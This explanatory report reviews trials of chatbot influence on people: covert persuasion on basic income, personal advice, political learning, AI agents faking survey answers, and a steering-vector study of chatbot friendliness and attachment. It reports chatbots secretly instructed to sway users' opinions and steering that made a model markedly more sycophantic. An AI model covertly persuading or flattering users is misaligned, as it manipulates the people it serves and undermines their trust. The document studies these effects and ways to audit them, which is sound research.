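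- **Covert persuasion** (1,422 people). The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do so briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- **Control** (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation** (632 people). These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

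Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and it touches on everyday topics such as jobs and money. They treated answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as votes. The open conversation shifted the vote 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's side, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive index of three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034, just large enough to pass the preregistered test.

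The 21 points are a share of voters, while the British figures are distances on a slider, so the two are not comparable. The average answers are easier to compare. The open conversation moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the AI's effect on opinions in the British expert trials. People in the covert arm moved about 1 point on the same scale.

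The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert arm had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then gave all three arms an economics news story and suggested topics to talk about, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations.

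The arguments were also short, with about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never encountered the argument, the estimated effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open effect. A few sentences in a chat about household bills apparently persuade people much less than a whole conversation about basic income.

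Secrecy was probably not the main problem. In an earlier side experiment on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to be positive about social media. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The chatbot was as secretive as in the main trial, but this time everyone had the conversation.

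Timing accounts for some of the difference between 1 and 21 points. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert arm had last read an argument days or weeks before the survey. In the British trials, most of the immediate effect disappeared within a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The gap would probably have narrowed by then, but nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

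People in the covert arm were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the trial can't show whether ordinary customers would have stopped using it.

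This kind of trial costs more per person than a single online sitting. Each participant could earn about $56 between assignment and the final survey, more than ten times the £3 assumed earlier for a persuasion trial. Recruiting from a voter list did not produce a representative sample either. Fewer than one in a thousand invited people enrolled, and Democrats made up 52% of those assigned to an arm but 39% of the voter file. A grant from Coefficient Giving paid for the research. Participants had consented to a study in which they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

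### Do the effects carry over to ordinary life?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can already use a machine that persuades better than any human, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them.

The usual explanation is attention. Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and a paid trial guarantees that participants receive it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter,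 against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Few people start these conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are also likely to follow it closely, and the opinions of people who follow politics closely tend to be the hardest to change.

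Competition weakens the effect further. In each trial, one side had the participant's attention for several minutes, with no opponent. During an election, the other party can use the same models, and both parties compete for attention with television, friends and whatever else is on people's phones. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that limited attention and existing opinions have always held back mass persuasion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

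These are good reasons to doubt that a 10-point effect in a trial means a 10-point effect in an election. The absence of visible campaigns is a much weaker reason for doubt. Covert campaigns are hidden by design, and a small effect would be invisible even if everyone knew about the campaign. Velez and colleagues could only just detect the effect of their own covert instructions, even though they had a control group and knew exactly who had received the instructions. An outsider looking at opinion polls has neither advantage, and polls move by a point for many other reasons. Velez and colleagues point out that a one-point shift can still decide a close election.

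The evidence may also be out of date. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the trials. But Linch also notes that published studies lag behind the newest models, and that experiments may not draw out a model's full ability. Similarly, the chatbot in the covert trial was deliberately restrained and had no special training in persuasion, so a company willing to take more risks might achieve more.

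Covert persuasion would also be easier to catch, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Such an audit would cost a government little. Auditors could learn that a company had started to push a policy, but not how many people had changed their minds.

The sceptics are probably right, at least for now, about chatbots that slip politics into other conversations. Their case is weaker for people who ask a chatbot a political question, because those people are already giving it their attention. Such conversations are a small share of the total, but at the rate Anthropic reported, a service with 100 million conversations a week would receive 10,000 requests a week for a voting recommendation.

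### What a field trial would have to randomise

Most trials so far have randomised what a chatbot says to people who are already talking to it. To estimate the effect of a real campaign, researchers would have to randomly choose some voters to receive a link to a political chatbot, send the others nothing, and compare the two groups, including the people who ignored the link.

Such a trial would have to be enormous. If 1% of the people who receive the link use it, and the conversation moves them by 10 points, the average effect on everyone invited is 0.1 points. Detecting that effect would take about 350,000 people per arm, by the earlier power calculation, and all of them would have to answer two surveys. Public records of who voted would remove the need for surveys, but the trial would still have to be very large. If the conversation raised turnout by 10 percentage points among the 1% who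 had it, and 70% of people would have voted anyway, the trial would need more than 3 million people per arm.

In a cheaper design, the researchers send the link to a million people, count how many open it, and randomly give those who do either a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. If 1% open it, each arm has 5,000 people, enough to detect a difference of 1 point if nearly all of them complete both surveys. Multiplying the effect by the share who opened the link gives the average effect for everyone invited. These participants would have chosen the conversation without payment, the condition that the paid trials could not reproduce.

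To test competition between chatbots, a trial needs four groups, who would hear from a chatbot on one side, a chatbot on the other, both or neither. If the two chatbots' effects cancel out, a government has less reason to worry about persuasion itself and more reason to make sure that both sides have access to equally good models. Researchers could also randomise the date of each person's follow-up survey, from one day to several months after the conversation, to learn how quickly the effect fades. Because people talk to their families and neighbours, assigning whole households or districts would be safer than assigning individuals, although it would further increase the number of participants needed.

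A government body could run the trial with the link through a charity or public health campaign that already contacts many people. Testing a chatbot that millions already use is harder, because only the company that runs it can change its instructions. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own service, but they had to pay people to use it.

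## A trial of personal advice

In July 2025, AISI tested what people do after a chatbot advises them about their own lives. In the trial, 2,302 British adults each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 95% of them returned and said what they had done since (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 250 people each. In eight groups, participants talked to GPT-4o about a problem in their lives. Each of these groups had a different combination of three possible changes to the model's instructions: more emphasis on safety, specific steps instead of general advice, and access to the participant's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth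 group, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice arms said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby arm. Neither the emphasis on safety nor the specific steps made a detectable difference.

### Why the comparison conversation matters

GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby group, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the researchers could ask both groups whether they had followed its advice. In the personal-advice group, 75.6% said they had, compared with nearly 60% in the hobby group, a gap of 16 points (95% interval 10 to 22). Because the hobby figure is also high, the 75.6% alone is weak evidence that chatbots have unusual power over private decisions. Both figures may be high perhaps because many suggestions are easy to act on or because people like to say yes.

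Even those 16 points don't measure how many people acted because of GPT-4o's advice, since the two groups received different advice. If a chatbot tells 100 people with back pain to see a doctor and 55 go, but 40 would have gone anyway, only 15 went because of the advice. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they were considering doing, let the chatbot advise a random half of them, and compare how many in each half did it.

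The hobby arm is more informative about well-being, which the researchers measured the same way for everyone. They combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared.

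In each arm, roughly 6% to 8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. More than 100 people deteriorated after taking advice from AI, but the rate in the hobby arm was about the same, so the advice was probably not a major cause. The hobby arm had only about 250 people, however, so the trial would probably have missed an increase from 7% to 10%.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it cannot show whether doing so was better or worse than not talking to one. Participants also used a safer chatbot than the public does, because a second AI model checked every reply and replaced any that looked potentially harmful, which happened for 22 participants. The trial tested the effect of a single conversation in a general sample, while the most alarming reports concern people in distress who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

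### What "I followed it" can show

Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants to report whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Participants may have forgotten what it suggested, counted a half-hearted attempt, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some advice, such as making more time for friends, is so vague that almost anyone could claim to have followed it. People who said they had followed the advice also reported better well-being, but this was equally true in the hobby arm. Some people may give positive answers to every question.

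The petition signatures and donations in AISI's other trials are stronger evidence because the researchers recorded the action itself. There is no such record of whether a person followed advice to apologise to their sister, for example. But for advice about health and careers, a government could ask participants for permission to check their medical appointments or job applications, which few universities could arrange on a large scale.

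The evidence on high-stakes advice is fairly weak for the same reason. An AI model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main advice in each conversation was. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice said they had followed it, and Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more is at stake. But their estimate suggested that people followed high-stakes advice less often, and its interval only just included zero. People who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to report following the advice, although 62% still did. Few conversations involved momentous decisions, and the researchers left the seven people in the top category out of their chart because there were too few to plot reliably. The trial therefore can't show how many people would leave a marriage or stop taking medicine because a chatbot told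 them to.

Access to personal details raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for this 4-point gain runs from almost nothing to 8 points. People in the personalised arms also had slightly better well-being at follow-up than those in the other advice arms, but no better than those in the hobby arm.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, found a different pattern among 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. After the first conversation, people in the two personalised arms were less willing to act on the advice than people in the control arm, though willingness then rose in every arm. Personal information can't fully explain the early gap, because one of the personalised chatbots was meant to use memories of earlier conversations and so far had only instructions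 on how to personalise. DeepMind also measured willingness on the day, while AISI asked about actions weeks later. Neither result is a strong basis for regulating chatbots' memory of their users.

### High ratings, similar donations

People can think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested this with 572 people and real money. About 420 of them decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and most of the others served as advisers. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third had no adviser.

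Participants rated the AI 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for being rational, trustworthy and convincing. A gap of that size would put the typical AI adviser above about four in five human advisers. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

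Maier and colleagues conclude in their title that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, but their sample was too small to establish this. Judging by the published intervals, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about £8 between the AI group and the group without an adviser. That is more than a quarter of the average donation without advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter to a charity. The AI group gave £4.60 less on average, and the data are compatible with anything from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase. Testing reliably for an effect of £4.60 would need more than 400 people in each group, about three times as many as the experiment had.

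The comparison between AI and human advisers is more precise, because people in those two groups stated a first choice before the conversation. There is also good reason to expect little difference between them, since the amounts advisers suggested averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. Yet when the researchers asked the model to decide for itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it endorsed people's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. A regulator who tested only the model's own choices would have expected it to make people far more generous.

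### What "representative" means

The participants in AISI's advice trial were paid volunteers from Prolific whose demographic make-up broadly resembled the census. AISI calls this sample representative. It is representative in the way a quota sample is, but British adults who never go online had no chance of taking part.

Volunteer samples are cheap because the volunteers have already signed up. AISI paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up. If the two sessions took an hour in total, paying everyone cost roughly £30,000. To recruit a probability sample, researchers would have to write to randomly chosen addresses, contact people again if they don't reply, and lend a device or send an interviewer to people who are offline. This recruitment can easily cost several times as much per person. A probability sample also works only if enough people agree to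 take part, and too few did in the American trial of covert persuasion.

Researchers often try to correct a sample by weighting it. In an invented trial, 1,000 people receive advice from a chatbot, and too many of them are young:

| Age | People in the sample | Share of the population | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 600 | 35% | 80% |
| 40 to 64 | 300 | 42% | 70% |
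| 65 and over | 100 | 23% | 50% |

In the sample, 480 + 210 + 50 = 740 people followed the advice, or 74%. To estimate the population's rate, the researchers multiply each age group's rate by its share of the population and add the results: 0.35 × 80 + 0.42 × 70 + 0.23 × 50 = 68.9%. The estimate is about 5 points lower than the sample's rate because younger people are overrepresented in the sample and follow the advice more often, as they did in AISI's trial.

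However, each of the 100 older people now counts as 2.3 people, and all of them go online and volunteer for studies. Suppose that a fifth of people over 65 are offline and that only 20% of that offline group would follow a chatbot's advice. The true rate would then be 44% for the age group and 67.5% for the population. Weighting by age could not reveal this error, because the sample contains nobody who is offline.

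Differences between arms often depend less on who takes part. If the invented trial also had a hobby arm, and its rate was 16 points lower in every age group, the gap would be 16 points with or without weights. The gap would change only if the effect differed between participants and everyone else. A quota sample can therefore be good enough for comparing chatbots, but a government should want a probability sample to estimate what percentage of the public follows AI advice.

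Surveys of volunteers can mislead, as a recent British case shows. In 2025 the Bible Society published a report claiming that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The data came from YouGov, whose respondents are volunteers. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the society withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its data. Pew Research Center pointed out that there was no clear evidence of a revival in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample of more than 3,000 adults.

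The Bible Society had delayed publishing its "Quiet Revival" report for three months to examine the data. But it told The Tablet (*Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*) that as a client it could not inspect the systems YouGov used to detect ineligible respondents. A government department that buys a sample should probably require that access in the contract.

### Fake respondents

People have long cheated in paid surveys by clicking at random or pretending to be someone else, and AI makes cheating easier. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself with coherent, plausible answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have ties to Prolific, replied that such warnings confuse the risk of an agent taking a whole survey with the risk of a real person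 asking a chatbot for help with some of the answers.

Estimates of how many agents take surveys differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) checked 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. Most of these looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. But Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders could not verify the results because they had no access to the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) used different tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4%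 of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be careless humans, but the range suggests that the choice of platform matters a lot.

The best evidence of whether people got help from a chatbot is their own chat histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) matched 712,930 submissions by survey workers to ChatGPT histories the workers had donated. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of submissions, and that rate had not detectably risen in more than three years. The true rate could be higher if workers who cheated were less willing to donate their histories or used other chatbots. Platforms have done little to discourage cheating, since workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the instructions forbade AI use.

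A low rate today is little reassurance, because agents have become so cheap. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on a survey that had paid human participants 75p. Three ran on a powerful desktop computer for the price of the electricity, and a fourth cost about 4 US cents per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed most clearly from humans', so the researchers recommend combining several checks, keeping some open-ended questions and verifying participants' identities. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a 2026 study of AI use by survey respondents, also recommends tracking keystrokes and telling people explicitly whether they may use AI.

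Strict screening can remove a large part of the sample without solving the problem of bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes a survey of 11,114 American volunteers. Of these, 9,151 passed trap questions, 5,745 passed a commercial screening system and 3,977 matched a record in a voter file. The trap questions nearly eliminated respondents' tendency to answer yes to everything, but voter-file matching made it worse. A government could instead give the same questions to a smaller probability sample and look for suspicious differences between the two samples. The survey firm SSRS describes this approach in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*.

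Fake respondents usually do more damage to a survey than to a randomised trial. If 5% of survey respondents say yes to everything, 5% of the public will appear to have done something that nobody has done, which is a serious problem when counting rare harms from chatbots. In a trial, random assignment spreads the fake respondents across the arms. If 5% of participants gave answers that had nothing to do with their conversation, a true gap of 16 points would shrink to about 15. A fake participant that is an AI agent, reading the conversation and responding to it, is a bigger problem for a trial, because the trial would then partly measure how one AI influences another.

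In the advice trial, AISI used GPT-4o to flag participants whose messages seemed to come from an AI, and excluded seven people (0.3% of the sample) after human reviewers agreed. The check could not detect someone who typed their own messages but used AI for the questionnaires. In Guntuku's data, half of the AI-assisted submissions involved questions with fixed answers, which leave no text to examine.

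### Joining a survey to an experiment

A trial can estimate how a chatbot affects its users, but a government also needs to know how many people use it that way. AISI and the government's AI Policy Directorate, with two outside researchers, estimated both in a study of political information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people who were eligible to vote in Britain's general election of July 2024, then ran trials with 2,858 other people.

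In the survey, 32% of recent chatbot users, or 13% of all respondents, said they had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. The figure depends on the wording, because only 9% picked chatbots from a list of places where they had found out about politics. The researchers recruited respondents online and weighted them by age and other traits, which lowered the share aged 25 to 34 from 19% to 14% and raised the share over 65 from 19% to 23%. The sample excludes people who are offline, who presumably seldom use chatbots, so the true share of voters may be somewhat below 13%.

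In the main trial, 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by similar amounts. The chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster. In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade users or to agree with them made no detectable difference to what they learned.

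The claim that chatbots work as well as search goes slightly beyond the evidence. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could still be meaningfully better or worse. Establishing equivalence would require the whole interval to fall within the negligible range. For comparison, the benefit of researching a topic at all was 0.26 on the same scale.

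Even so, this is a good model for other questions. The same survey found that 18% of recent chatbot users, or about 7.5% of all respondents, had asked about personal issues such as health or relationships. If 75.6% of those who asked would say they followed the advice, as in AISI's trial, that comes to nearly 6% of voters in a four-week period.

This estimate is rough, and chatbot use has grown since 2024. It also assumes that people who seek a chatbot's advice on their own respond to it as paid study participants do. In AISI's advice trial, participants who reported more experience with chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice. The real figure could therefore be higher.

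## A four-week trial of attachment to a chatbot

The advice trial tested a single 20-minute conversation, which was too short to show whether people become dependent on a chatbot. Between April and June 2025, AISI and the University of Oxford ran the month-long trial that Gausen later presented. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly the chatbot was steered to befriend them.

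A computer randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with one of five levels of friendliness, either with or without access to summaries of earlier conversations. It also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their personal and emotional lives or British government policy, and each day they picked a subject from a list of 25. The three random assignments give 20 combinations with only about 100 people in each, but, as in the largest persuasion trial, every participant's data helps to estimate all three effects, those of friendliness, memory and type of conversation.

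In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people were randomly assigned in the same way but talked to the chatbot in only one session, then answered a survey about a month later. A further 297 people helped calibrate the levels of friendliness beforehand.

Kirk and colleagues varied a trait they call "relationship-seeking". At the friendly end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences, and told users more about itself as conversations went on. At the cold end, it was formal and kept to the task.

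### How a steering vector works

The researchers made the chatbot friendlier by changing the numbers inside the model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, rather than giving it written instructions, the more obvious method.

When a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which recalculates it, before the model produces its next word. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations pushes the model's replies towards a particular trait:

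new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At a dose of zero, the model behaves as usual. As an invented example with only three numbers, suppose the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the friendliness vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.1). A dose of 0.5 changes the activations to (2.2, −0.9, 0.45), and the reply becomes somewhat friendlier. A dose of −1 changes them to (1.6, −1.2, 0.6), and the reply becomes colder.

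Finding a vector that worked took four steps:

1. Three AI models wrote 5,510 test cases that paired a friendly response with a cold one. Another model graded the cases, and the researchers kept the 89% with good grades. Splitting the longer conversations at each turn gave them 16,141 examples.
2. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly responses more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. Llama's own parameters stayed the same.
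3. The researchers tried vectors at nine different layers and looked for the best balance between control over friendliness and coherent replies. They chose layer 31. Vectors in the middle layers worked better than vectors near the beginning or end.
4. The 297 people in the calibration study rated conversations at different doses. Between −1 and 1, their ratings of friendliness rose steadily with the dose and their ratings of coherence hardly changed. Larger doses risked making the replies worse, so the researchers settled on −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

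For each example in the second step, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(d × β × (F − C))

The program sets d to +1 or −1 at random and adds d × v to the activations. F is the resulting change in the log probability of the friendly response, and C is the change for the cold response. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. The loss falls if the friendly response gains more than the cold one when d is +1, or less when d is −1. The program therefore learns a single vector that makes the model friendlier when added and colder when subtracted.

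### Why the researchers did not use written instructions

Steering gave the researchers finer control than written instructions did. On a 10-point friendliness scale, scored by an AI grader, one unit of steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points. An equivalent step in the written instructions raised GPT-4o's score by 0.78 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83.

Steering was also harder for users to undo than written instructions. If a user tells an over-friendly chatbot to behave more like a tool and it complies, the user has in effect left their arm of the trial. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models with written instructions became 3.9 to 4.5 points less friendly, while the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25 points.

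However, that test used doses of −1.5 and 1.5, which are stronger than any in the trial. Without steering, Llama was as easy to shift as the other models, moving 4.2 points. A dose of 0.5 probably protects less than a dose of 1.5, so some participants may have been able to change the chatbot's assigned manner through conversation. The main comparisons are between the two friendlier levels and the two colder ones, and they exclude the unsteered level.

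Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from sycophancy rather than friendliness. A government that wanted to regulate one of these traits would need a trial that separates them, perhaps by training a second vector for sycophancy and varying the two independently.

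A government with an open-weight model and the staff to train the vector can use this method without any company's permission. It can't steer ChatGPT or Claude from outside the companies that run them, because steering requires access to the model's activations.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, from *wanting*, the drive to do it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this gap between wanting and liking. They asked participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and every Friday about attachment. They measured wanting by how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and they call this measure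 separation distress.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Friendlier chatbots compared with colder ones, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
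| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Within a month, the friendlier chatbots lost most of their lead in how engaging users found them. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while the colder chatbots' ratings rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from people finding the colder chatbots more engaging. Users' first impressions therefore overstate how much they will value a friendly manner later, which matters to developers who train models on ratings of single conversations.

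Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier chatbots. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is normal in a good marriage for excitement to fade as attachment deepens. They consider this case different because the feeling of being understood also declined, by 1.7 points a week, and faster with friendlier chatbots. Even so, people who talked to the friendlier chatbots felt better understood over the month as a whole.

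The rise in separation distress came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks the statement was about a break until Monday, so the last answer may measure something different from the first three. Some of the sadness may also have been about losing a small regular income and finishing a study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. Neither explanation accounts for the gap between friendly and cold chatbots, because people in every arm faced the same ending and the same loss of pay.

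Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, around 0.5, and was lower at the highest dose, perhaps because the chatbot seemed fake. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact peak is uncertain, but it is probably close to the friendliness of commercial chatbots. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.27. A rule against only the friendliest chatbots would therefore miss the ones that people become most attached to.

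People who discussed their personal lives also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, a larger effect than that of friendliness. Part of this difference comes from the measure of reliance, which includes whether people acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information. People can try advice about sleeping badly that evening, but they usually have nothing to act on after debating NHS reform. Memory of past conversations made little difference, although most people whose chatbot had memory noticed it.

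### Saying goodbye

Saying that one feels sad takes little effort, so Kirk and colleagues also measured whether participants would give up time for the chatbot. When participants had finished everything else, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay for the session was fixed, so those who stayed were not paid for the extra time.

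About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the choice partly reflects attachment. But people also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The share was high at both the coldest and the moderately friendly levels, and it did not differ significantly overall between friendlier and colder chatbots. At the coldest level, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels. Perhaps they wanted to see how such a formal chatbot would respond to a farewell and found the reply unpleasant.

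In the month-long trial, 44% of people said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. The probability of saying goodbye was therefore a little over half again as high, while the odds, meaning the number who said goodbye divided by the number who didn't, roughly doubled. Kirk and colleagues describe people in the month-long trial as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, which is true of the odds but not the probability. The same distinction matters for the trial's best-known claim about harm.

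### One extra person in every 20 or 23

Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot each trended up or down. Both rose for 44.8% of people and both fell for 19.1%. For 12.7%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23.4% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

They then estimated how many people would have to talk to a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one for one more person to show this pattern. Different versions of the paper give 20 (odds ratio 1.32) and 23 (odds ratio 1.28). Both sets of figures imply that about 21% of people with colder chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 25% or 26% of people with friendlier ones. For example, rates of 21% and 25.35% give odds of 0.21/0.79 = 0.266 and 0.2535/0.7465 = 0.340, which is a ratio of 1.28, and the difference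 of 4.35 percentage points is one person in 23.

So most of the people with a "dependency" pattern would have had it anyway, including many who talked to a cold chatbot about government policy. Liking fell for 42.5% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants would show both, which is the "dependency" pattern, but only 23.4% did. People who came to like the chatbot less also tended to want it less.

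The sorting ignores the size of the changes. A person whose liking slipped from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 30 to 32 gets the same label as someone who came to dislike the chatbot and was distraught at losing it. In a separate analysis that accounted for size, Kirk and colleagues found that the gap between wanting and liking grew more in the companionship conditions, by a substantial 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. But the gap can widen just because people get bored with a friendly chatbot, even if they want it no more than before.

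The trial was also small for detecting a difference of this size. The comparison had two of the five levels on each side, or about 800 people per side. By the earlier power formula for yes-or-no outcomes, a trial needs about 1,100 people per side for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 26%, and nearly 1,500 for a rise of 4.35 points. With 800, the chance was between 54% and 66%. When a trial has low power, statistically significant results tend to be inflated by chance, so the true difference may well be smaller.

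The uncertainty is large in any case. A rough 95% interval around the 5-point difference runs from 1 to 9 points, or from one extra person in more than 100 to one in 11. Kirk and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase and so halves the p-value. Their one-sided p-values are 0.012 for the estimate of 20 and 0.025 for the estimate of 23. In a two-sided test, the second would be right at the conventional limit of 0.05.

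The result was stronger when friendliness and topic were combined. The difference between people who discussed their personal lives with a friendlier chatbot and people who discussed policy with a colder one was one extra person in 12 (one-sided p = 0.004). This comparison is closer to how people use companion apps, and a trial with about 400 people per side could detect an effect of this size, but the result still depends on the same labels. The trial should be repeated before a government quotes any of these figures in a regulation. If the true effect of friendliness alone is 3 points, the repeat would need about 3,000 people per side.

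The word "dependency" also needs care because the trial's measure of wanting covers only one of the four signs that psychologists who study attachment usually look for, distress at separation. The other three are wanting to be near someone, turning to them for comfort, and gaining the confidence to face the world from knowing they are there. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can be meaningful but found too little evidence to show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

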